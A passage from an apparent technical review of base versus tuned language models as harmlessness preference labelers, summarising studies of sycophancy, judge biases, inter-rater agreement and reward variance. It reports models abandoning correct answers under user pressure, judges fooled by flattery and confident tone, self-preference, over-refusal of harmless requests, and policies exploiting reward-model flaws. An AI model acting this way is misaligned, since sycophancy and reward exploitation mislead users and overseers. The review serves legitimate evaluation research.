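Tuning also multiplied the preferred answer's lead by between two and twenty, so a tuned model could change its answer less often than its base version even when the suggestion shifted its log-odds more. The larger lead protects hard labels, which change only if the shift exceeds the lead. It doesn't protect soft labels, because the target score gap is the log-odds and moves by the whole shift. Suppose a tuned labeler gives the objection to breaking into wifi a probability of 0.98, and the user's opinion then lowers the log-odds by three units. The label falls to 0.71, which still favours the objection, but the target gap drops from 3.89 to 0.89. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 3 would reduce the shift to one unit, but would also shrink the lead to a third.

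The other behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. Yao and colleagues tested this by replying to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. Tuned models abandoned more than half of their weakly held answers, and some abandoned many firmly held ones. This is the clearest way in which tuning makes an assistant more sycophantic, but it matters less for a labeler, which reads a finished conversation and has given no earlier answer for the user to dispute. Deference to a claim in the prompt is more relevant to labeling, and both base and tuned models show it.

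Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reach a different conclusion using five matched pairs of base and tuned models. They count the times a model switched from a correct answer to the one suggested by a hint, a misleading example or a similar cue. Four of the base models switched only 0.2% to 4% as many times as their tuned versions. These are raw counts, so a base model that answered fewer questions correctly without the cue also had fewer chances to switch. That may explain part of the conflict with Yao and colleagues, whose base models changed their answers readily.

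The exception was the base version of Qwen2.5, which switched 5,580 times, while its tuned version switched about 3,680 times. Gupta and colleagues point out that Alibaba used tuned Qwen2 models to filter Qwen2.5's pretraining data and write some of it, though they couldn't test whether that was the cause.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a similar clue in OLMo 3 7B. They gave the model a short account, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy, followed by a verdict written as the assistant's. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. Before midtraining, the model was 24 percentage points more likely to drop the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. Midtraining introduced instruction data, and within its first 2,000 steps the gap grew to 59 points. A recent base model may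 therefore be as sycophantic as an assistant, because it has already learned from assistant text. Across 29 lineages, the median change from base model to final version was about 11 points, with sycophancy rising in some lineages and falling in others.

In Llama 3.1 8B, tuning seems to strengthen a mechanism the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of the text, before and after tuning. The ten strongest heads in later layers had almost the same effect on agreement in both versions, while the ten strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect in the tuned version as in the base model.

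### Sycophancy in judges

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured sycophancy in judges. They started with pairs of responses that people had compared. A language model rewrote the worse response so that it agreed with or flattered the user, and removed any flattery from the better one. A stronger model then checked that the better response was still better. The researchers counted how many of a judge's correct choices became wrong after the rewriting. They repeated the test for length, confident tone and added detail such as exact figures and technical terms.

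| Judge | Flattery | Length | Confident tone | Added detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% | 66.0% | 35.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 27.6% | 36.2% | 23.3% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.2% | 22.5% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.1% | 11.2% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Reward model from Llama 3.1 8B base | 18.8% | 31.8% | 20.6% | 38.2% |
| Reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19.8% | 38.2% | 20.7% | 18.9% |
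| Reward model from Tülu 3 8B | 20.5% | 30.8% | 18.6% | 14.8% |

Each percentage is a share of the choices that the judge had got right before the rewriting.

The last three rows come closest to a matched comparison, because all three reward models descend from Llama 3.1 8B. Their flattery rates are practically the same, given a margin of error of about five points on roughly 240 choices each. The model built on the base version was much more easily misled by added detail. This is only indirect evidence about labelers, because all three models had been through preference training, possibly on different data.

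Stronger general-purpose judges were least affected by these cues, while some judges trained for evaluation did badly. Prometheus 7B failed on 45.4% of the flattery pairs and 68.4% of the confident ones. The measure also picks up some random error. Across all 12 biases tested, the rewriting turned 384 of Claude's correct choices into wrong ones and 291 wrong choices into correct ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 1,087 and 118, a much clearer sign of bias.

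### Salient cues in labels from base models

Canavan and colleagues studied how such cues affect labels elicited from base versions of Llama 3.1. They got the labels by prompting, including bootstrapping, and with linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer from a model's internal activations. They trained some probes without labels and others on easy labeled questions, such as which of two numbers is larger.

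The first test resembles preference labeling. The model reads a school mathematics problem and two solutions, one of them correct, and judges whether the first is more correct than the second. In the sycophancy version, the prompt adds that the person asking isn't sure, but a professor gave a particular answer. That answer matches one of the two solutions, chosen at random, so it doesn't indicate which is correct. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense did so by less than 2.

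Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer was more salient to the model than the other two cues. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, labels from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only ensembles of one type of probe avoided this. When they asked whether news comments were sexually explicit, labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. A labeler that follows such cues could easily mistake rudeness for harm and prefer a polite reply that helps with a break-in to a curt refusal.

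The methods also performed poorly when nearly all the training examples were of one kind. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on easy questions reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Preference labeling can avoid this imbalance, because presenting each comparison in both directions gives one true claim and one false one.

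The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objective answer. A good labeler would be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions scores near the middle. The researchers measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores for mathematics and X is an equal mixture of both sets. It is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and close to 100% if the scores for opinions cluster tightly around the average mathematics score. No method without labels for the task reached 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8. If the two sets have the same average, a relative confidence of 60% means that scores for opinions still spread 82% as widely as scores for mathematics. Base models' good calibration on exam questions therefore doesn't guarantee labels near 0.5 where people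 reasonably disagree. The mixture was artificial, though, and some methods mainly learned to tell the two datasets apart.

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining many probes would help, since at least some might have learned the right concept. They combined 128 or 256 at a time, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on easy questions. This made labels more robust to some cues, but no combination worked reliably, because combining probes can't correct for a cue that most of them follow.

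The study is good evidence that labels from base models show some sycophancy. It didn't include a tuned model, so it doesn't show that base models are worse.

### Preference for familiar text

Judges often favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and on average a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only 8 of 20 models favoured their own responses, while 9, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, undervalued theirs. Reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias, according to *Beyond the Surface* (2025).

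A model may also prefer its own response because that response is better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) therefore counts self-preference as illegitimate only when independent judges prefer the other response. It tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for self-preference, and the judges named in the other self-preference studies are also assistants.

The bias extends to models that make similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark other models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured similarity by how much more two models' answers agreed than their accuracy would predict. Scores rose with similarity for every judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for the answering model's accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For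 example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) likewise found that most judges favoured models related to them more strongly than people and unrelated judges did.

All nine of Goel and colleagues' judges were instruction-tuned. A base labeler might well have the same bias, because a judge will tend to mark a mistake as correct if it would make the same mistake itself, and models can share mistakes they learned in pretraining.

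*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model judges students trained on its own responses. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote responses to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set. The teachers then judged the students against one another. For a pair of students, the leakage score is the average percentage by which each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its mean win rate under the two teachers.

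With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and Mistral as the student, the leakage score was 28.7% on one benchmark. If each student won half its comparisons overall, that score would mean it won 64% when its own teacher judged and 36% when the other teacher did. With GPT-4o and Llama as teachers, the average score was close to zero for both student models, so leakage doesn't affect every pair. All the judges were tuned, and only the students began as base models.

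In the standard labeling procedure, one policy writes both responses, so the labeler rarely compares its own text with another model's. It can still prefer the response that sounds more like its own writing, which would push the policy towards the labeler's style. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a policy on a strong assistant's responses and then uses the same assistant to label preferences and judge the result. An unrelated model or human judges would give a fairer measure of whether the policy had improved.

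### Length, confidence and refusals

In every row of the table from Zhou and colleagues' tests, length misled the judges more than flattery did. Confident tone had about as much effect as flattery. The reward model that started from base Llama was no more affected by a confident tone than the one that started from instruction-tuned Llama. It was slightly less affected by length, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Neither result suggests that a developer could avoid these biases just by choosing a base model.

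People also tend to choose longer responses, sometimes for good reasons. *PRIMEAPE* therefore measures length bias as the difference between how often a judge and a human prefer the longer response. A labeler that prefers longer responses as often as people do has no bias on this measure, but will still train the policy to write long responses.

Zhou and colleagues' 12 biases don't include a preference for stock refusals, though this preference matters more for harmlessness labels than most of the 12. Tuned labelers could have learned it from human feedback, since Anthropic's early crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies and other developers may have trained on similar choices. A base model hasn't had this training, but its pretraining data may include many refusals in chatbot transcripts. A developer could test both kinds of model by having them compare a bare refusal with a correct answer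 to a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. A labeler that rates the refusal as less harmful is responding to the form of the reply.

### Whether the two kinds of labeler can check each other

A second labeler is useful as a check only if it makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues build on a measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

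Agreement here means that both labelers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often two labelers with those accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose each labeler is right on 80% of pairs. With independent errors, k is 0 and both are wrong on 4% of pairs, so their disagreements reveal 80% of each labeler's mistakes. If k is 0.5, both are wrong on 12% of pairs, and disagreements reveal only 40% of each labeler's mistakes.

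Huang and Cai's results give some reason to expect base and tuned labelers to make different errors. They tested how well a base model's responses to pressure predicted which questions its tuned version would give way on, after accounting for the base model's answers without pressure. The responses to pressure typically removed only 3% of the remaining prediction error, and never more than 31%. But tuned models that shared a base differed from one another too, so a second tuned labeler might be as useful as a base one. The experiment also tested assistants under pressure rather than labelers comparing responses.

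Other results suggest that base and tuned models share errors. The same sources persuade both, and the reward models built on base and tuned versions of Llama were about equally susceptible to flattery. Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

Base and assistant-tuned labelers probably differ enough for their disagreements to be worth reviewing by hand, but not enough for their agreement to prove that a label is correct. A developer should also have people check a random sample of the pairs on which both labelers agree, especially where the user has expressed an opinion, because a bias that both share will never show up as a disagreement.

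## Measuring agreement between labelers and people

A developer who has people check a sample of labels usually gets one number, such as 72% agreement. Whether that number is good depends on how often the labeler and the people would agree by chance and how often people agree with each other. People disagree a lot about harm, and the usual ways of building an answer key hide much of that disagreement.

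### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label:

P_o = items with matching labels / all items

Lee and colleagues scored their labelers by rounding each soft label to a hard one and marking it correct if it matched the human choice, so a label of 0.51 counted the same as one of 0.99.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

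κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

The chance agreement P_e is the sum, over all categories, of the share of items one rater puts in the category times the share the other rater puts in it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose a labeler and a person compare 100 pairs of responses in random order and agree on 80. Each picks (A) about half the time, so P_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Now suppose they rate 100 single responses, each calls 90 of them harmless, and they agree on 80. P_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. The low figure is fair because each rater called ten responses harmful, and the 20 disagreements mean that they never chose the same one.

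For pairs in random order, kappa is always 2P_o − 1, which is just percent agreement on another scale. Kappa is more informative for ratings of single responses, where harmful ones are often rare. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic evaluators with human labels on 1,040 responses to attacks, 48 of which people had marked as harmful. The table gives agreement and kappa, calculated from the evaluators' errors, for three of the eight and for a hypothetical evaluator that labels everything harmless.

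| Evaluator | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 97.8% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 0.21 |
| Always "harmless" | 48 | 0 | 95.4% | 0 |

The evaluator that doesn't use the response has higher percent agreement than OpenAI Moderation. Kappa also depends on the cutoff for counting a response as harmful. One judge's scores from 1 to 5 had a kappa of 0.65 when the cutoff was 3 and 0.31 when it was 5.

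Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more raters, with P_o as the average share of rater pairs that agree on an item. The raters can change from item to item, but each item needs the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

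| Data | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| One labeler and one person choosing between responses in random order | Percent agreement |
| Two raters marking single responses as harmless or harmful | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more ratings of every response, in unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ratings on a scale, or different numbers of ratings per response | Krippendorff's alpha |

Reporting several measures of agreement helps when nearly all the ratings fall in one category. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports percent agreement, alpha, and Gwet's AC2, a coefficient meant for skewed data.

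### How much people agree about harm

While collecting the preference data behind Anthropic's early assistants, Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with their crowdworkers' on about 320 test items, which covered more than harmlessness. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, a kappa of only 0.26 if chance agreement was 50%. The researchers suspected the sample was poor, because their reward models also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. They had selected crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations, without checking whether the workers' choices agreed with anyone else's.

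An agreement rate of 63% between raters limits what any labeler can score. If two raters are each right with probability h and make independent errors, they agree with probability h² + (1 − h)². Setting this to 0.63 gives h of about 0.76, so even a labeler that was always right would agree with one of these raters only about 76% of the time. Lee and colleagues' best prompt for harmlessness agreed with choices from the same data collection 72% of the time, which is quite good if the ceiling is 76% rather than 100%. The estimate is rough because it treats researchers and crowdworkers as equally accurate.

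Noisy raters also make labelers look more alike than they are. With h at 0.76, a labeler that is right on 95% of pairs would agree with a rater 73% of the time, and one that is right on 85% would agree 68% of the time, so a gap of ten points shrinks to five.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations in which someone had tried to make an assistant say something bad. The reviewers and the person who had made the attempt rated its success on a five-point scale, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised kappa to 0.49, and leaving out that person's rating raised it to 0.55. Some of the first increase probably comes from the coefficient, since Fleiss' kappa counts ratings one point apart as complete disagreement.

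Agreement varies widely across newer safety datasets. In *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 on 100 items about jailbreak attempts. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), annotators disagreed about harmful content in under 5% of cases. But kappa was 0.55 in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which deliberately collected borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of only 0.20 for DICES-350, a set of conversations that people from varied backgrounds rated for safety. Agreement can also depend on which model's responses people are rating, even within one study. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.82 for GPT-4o's outputs and 0.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

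Much of this variation probably comes from the choice of material. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most on prompts of middling to fairly high harm, and the paper notes that safety datasets contain too many clear-cut cases. High human agreement may therefore mean that a dataset leaves out the hard questions. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones, but such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while the content of the prompts explained 27%.

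People can also read the same guidelines differently. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models the policy each annotator seems to follow, which could help a developer tell a careless annotator from one with a different idea of safety.

### How an answer key can favour one labeler

An answer key made from majority votes leaves out disagreement among raters. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the explanation of why breaking into a neighbour's wifi is wrong, and 30% prefer the bare refusal. Two random raters agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A labeler that always picks the explanation agrees with a random rater 70% of the time and with the majority 100% of the time. It seems far more reliable than a person, though it may have no more information about the request than the raters do. Scoring against majorities also rewards extreme probabilities, so it can make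 a tuned labeler look better than it is and give a base model no credit for labels that match how people are divided.

Removing close calls has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which annotators had been highly confident, but didn't apply this filter to the dialogue tasks. This may partly explain why their labeler agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs and at most 72% of harmlessness pairs. Bai and colleagues had already removed some close calls from the harmlessness data by discarding every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed the weakest available preference.

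A filter can even reverse a ranking. Imagine that 60% of pairs are clear and 40% are close, and that two labelers have these accuracies:

| Labeler | Clear pairs | Close pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 55% | 79% |
| Y | 90% | 70% | 82% |

Y is better overall, but X scores higher if the developer tests only clear pairs. If X also gives its choice a probability of 0.95 every time, it looks perfectly calibrated on the clear pairs but is badly overconfident on the close ones. Filtering out the close pairs can hide the overconfidence that tuning often causes. It is unknown whether a base model or its tuned version would resemble Y, because nobody has published their accuracy on clear and close harmlessness pairs separately.

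Measured agreement also depends on who the raters are. If the crowdworkers who supply the reference labels like evasive replies, the comparison favours a labeler tuned on similar people's preferences.

In some pairs, neither response is better. Lee and colleagues had people rate the final policies' responses for harmlessness one at a time because many were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. If an answer key forces a choice on such pairs, its choices are close to random, and no labeler can be expected to match them more than about half the time.

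### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Kappa has no cutoff that shows a labeler is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) instead propose testing whether the model represents a group of people as well as one of its members does, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their test needs at least three human annotators and typically 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. On each item, it checks whether the model or the omitted annotator agrees more closely with the remaining annotators, and a tie counts in favour of both. Suppose the model does better on 18 of 100 items, the person on 12, and they tie on 70. The model is then at least as good as the person on 88% of items, and the person is at least as good as the model on 82%.

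The model wins against that person if its percentage is significantly higher than the person's percentage minus an allowance ε for the cost of human work, so a slightly worse model can still win. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. In the example, the difference of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.055. The model is therefore about 2.9 standard errors above the threshold with ε at 0.1, which is enough to win, but only 1.1 above it with ε at 0, which is not. The procedure repeats this for every annotator, corrects for the number of tests, and approves the model if it wins against at least half of them.

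Calderon and colleagues tried six assistant-tuned models on ten datasets. MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations, was the closest to preference labeling. None of the models passed the test on MT-Bench without examples, even though GPT-4o matched the majority choice 68% of the time and the experts matched one another only 66% of the time. Comparing those two figures would be misleading, because a majority is usually easier to match than an individual. However, Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always predicts the majority vote is optimal under the test when the score is accuracy.

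The original test needs the same annotators to label every item, which is rare in preference data. Omar and colleagues remove this requirement by repeatedly drawing three human ratings per item, replacing one with the model's, and recalculating Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if they can be confident that the replacement adds no more than 10% to the disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha. A human alpha of 0.90 may therefore fall to 0.89, and one of 0.20 may fall to 0.12.

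The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. On one image dataset with known answers, eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate setups did.

On the DICES-350 safety ratings, four models passed the test when the researchers pooled all the raters. When they repeated it within each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latinx raters, and only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement (alpha) is below 0.2, and agreement on this dataset is right at that limit. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1.

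### When more than one rating is defensible

On most rating forms, raters must pick one answer even when they think a response could reasonably count as either harmful or harmless. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* how this can distort a comparison of judges. They distinguish this forced choice from a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable.

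Suppose 40% of raters think a response is harmful, 20% think it is harmless, and 40% find both answers defensible. If raters must pick one answer and the undecided all choose "harmless", it wins by 60% to 40%. Yet 80% of raters would accept "harmful" and only 60% would accept "harmless". A labeler that rates both answers defensible but picks "harmful" out of caution would be marked wrong. Base and tuned labelers may well differ in which answer they pick in such cases. If they do, scoring them against the majority answer would measure that tendency as well as their judgement.

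In a case study on toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues had to guess what proportion of people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Assuming 30%, the judge that most often matched the majority label made the same allow-or-block decisions as people on 55% of comments, while the best available judge did so on 84%. Assuming zero, choosing the judge by majority matches worked best. Forced choices alone can't show which assumption is right. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and finds that standard validation can select a judge as much as 31% worse than the one response sets would select.

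The simplest remedy for preference labels is to let people answer "both are acceptable". In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced choices per item.

### Correcting a judge's totals

Developers also use judges to estimate rates, such as how often a trained assistant gives harmful responses. A judge that errs more in one direction will bias the estimate. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), for example, three people reviewed 76 responses that a judge had called safe and 76 it had called unsafe. They disagreed with at most 4% of the "safe" verdicts but 7% to 20% of the "unsafe" ones, depending on the person.

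A small set of human labels can correct for this. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines two methods. One comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen devised it in 1978 for screening tests. If θ is the true rate of harmful responses, q₁ the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and q₀ the share of harmless ones that it passes, then the judge flags a proportion

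p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of an assistant's responses, and q₁ and q₀ are estimated from a human-labeled sample as 0.80 and 0.95. The corrected rate is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. If the true q₀ is 0.92, which is within the margin of error for a sample of 180 harmless responses, the corrected rate is 5.6%. The denominator, Youden's J, is zero for a judge no better than chance, and the correction becomes very unstable as J gets small.

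The other method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

θ = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in the sample)

If people call 10% of the sample harmful, while the judge flags 13% of the sample and 12% of all responses, then λ = 0.6 gives an estimate of 10% + 0.6 × (12% − 13%) = 9.4%. The method chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

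Both methods can fail when a developer compares two models using human labels from only one of them. Fiedler had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with shared human labels, put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so one set of error rates didn't fit both. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

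The same problem arises when comparing an assistant trained on a base model's labels with one trained on a tuned model's labels. A judge may make different errors on each assistant's responses, so the comparison needs human labels for responses from both. These corrections also apply only to totals. They can't identify which labels are wrong, so they can't be used to fix a set of preference labels before training.

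### Agreement on shared mistakes

High agreement with people is good evidence that a labeler has learned what those people's judgements have in common, which may include their mistakes. If raters and labeler both prefer the longer response regardless of content, agreement rises. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with its human raters. Percent agreement also gives every pair equal weight, so preferring usable instructions for a weapon lowers a labeler's score by the same amount as misjudging which of two polite refusals is kinder.

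Agreement between two models is even harder to interpret, because they may share mistakes from pretraining. Two labelers that are each right on 80% of pairs agree on 68% of them (a kappa of 0.36) if their errors are independent, and on all of them (a kappa of 1) if they make exactly the same errors. The labels are equally accurate in both cases.

More votes from the same kinds of rater won't expose errors those raters share. A better check uses pairs of responses constructed so that the right answer is known, such as a good response and a copy with a dangerous instruction inserted. If base and tuned labelers both prefer the altered copy, both are wrong despite agreeing.

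## Which labeler properties predict the trained model's behaviour

Labels that agree well with people don't guarantee that the trained assistant will behave well, which is what a developer cares about most. Those who favour base labelers and those who favour tuned ones both assume that tuning makes the important difference. A third view is that tuning matters less than properties a developer can measure in either kind of labeler: how accurate its labels are, what its errors have in common, how widely the resulting rewards spread, and how well these properties suit the policy being trained. Most of the evidence for this view comes from research on reward models, so applying it to labelers requires a further inference.

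### What to measure in the trained assistant

An assistant can be harmless just by refusing everything, so a developer needs to know how often it responds harmfully compared with equally helpful assistants, and how often it refuses harmless requests (over-refusal). The developer also needs to know whether both rates stay about the same on kinds of prompts that weren't in its training.

Suppose one assistant responds harmfully to 4% of dangerous requests and refuses 15% of harmless ones, while another has rates of 6% and 2%. A test with only dangerous requests would favour the first, though many developers would prefer the second. It is fairer to save copies of each assistant during training and compare the harmlessness of equally helpful copies.

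None of the reward-model studies below measures all of this. Most score the trained policies with another reward model, as a proxy for human judgement, or with benchmarks of chat, mathematics and code. Their findings about how training works probably also apply to harmlessness, but the sizes of the correlations may not.

### The weak link between accuracy and results

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier papers in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better policies. Xueru Wen and colleagues also questioned how the field evaluates reward models in a 2024 paper.

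*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better chat performance, and that a reward model's weaknesses mattered more. The policy raised its reward by writing longer responses when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, trained a small policy with each of six reward models. The reward models' accuracy at predicting individual users' preferences had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the policies' results. Ma and colleagues call their test a faithful predictor, and it predicted those results better than two older tests. But with six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

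### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for the weak link based on reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the policy is likely to write for a given prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled responses, so it depends on how far apart the scores are, whereas accuracy depends only on their order.

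Distances matter because reinforcement learning makes a response more probable to the extent that its reward exceeds the policy's average. In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and the policy turns these numbers into probabilities. Without a drift penalty, the logit of response y changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the response's probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. The average reward then rises at the rate

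Σ π(y)² (r(y) − V)² ≤ Σ π(y) (r(y) − V)² = reward variance

The inequality holds because no probability is greater than 1. If all the likely responses score about the same, the average reward can hardly change.

Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for language models in general, with the drift penalty included. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's scores.

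The effect appears in an invented example where a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi. Both reward models rank four responses correctly and use the full range from −1 to 1.

| Response | Policy's probability | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why it is wrong | 0.200 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Names an app for the break-in | 0.299 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
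| Also suggests burgling the house | 0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward variance | | 0.41 | 0.005 |

Nearly all of the second model's range comes from its low score for a response that the policy almost never writes. By the formula for logits, the log-odds of the explanation over the app initially rise 18 times as fast with the first model as with the second.

A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to improve a policy. Razin and colleagues also prove that an inaccurate one can work quickly, for policies in which each response has its own logit. The reward model can misrank nearly every pair, as long as it scores one good response far above the rest and the policy sometimes produces that response. They conclude that at almost any level of accuracy some reward models work quickly and others slowly, not that accuracy is bad.

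The best reward model also depends on the policy, because different policies produce different responses. A policy that usually names the app needs rewards that separate naming it from refusing, while one that already refuses needs rewards that separate a refusal from an explanation. A labeler that can make only the first distinction could therefore produce useful labels for one assistant and nearly useless ones for another. This claim about labelers is an inference, since the theorem is about reward models.

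To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM to supply the "true" rewards. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy, Pythia 2.8B, and from other sources. They made a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five mixtures, with all rewards on a common scale.

| Source of rewards | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
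|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true rewards | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True rewards | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to train with.

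For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy exploited their flaws. Reward variance is thus a better guide to the speed of training, and accuracy to how long training can safely continue. The reward models that were accurate only on responses from other sources did badly, and the policy tended to exploit them.

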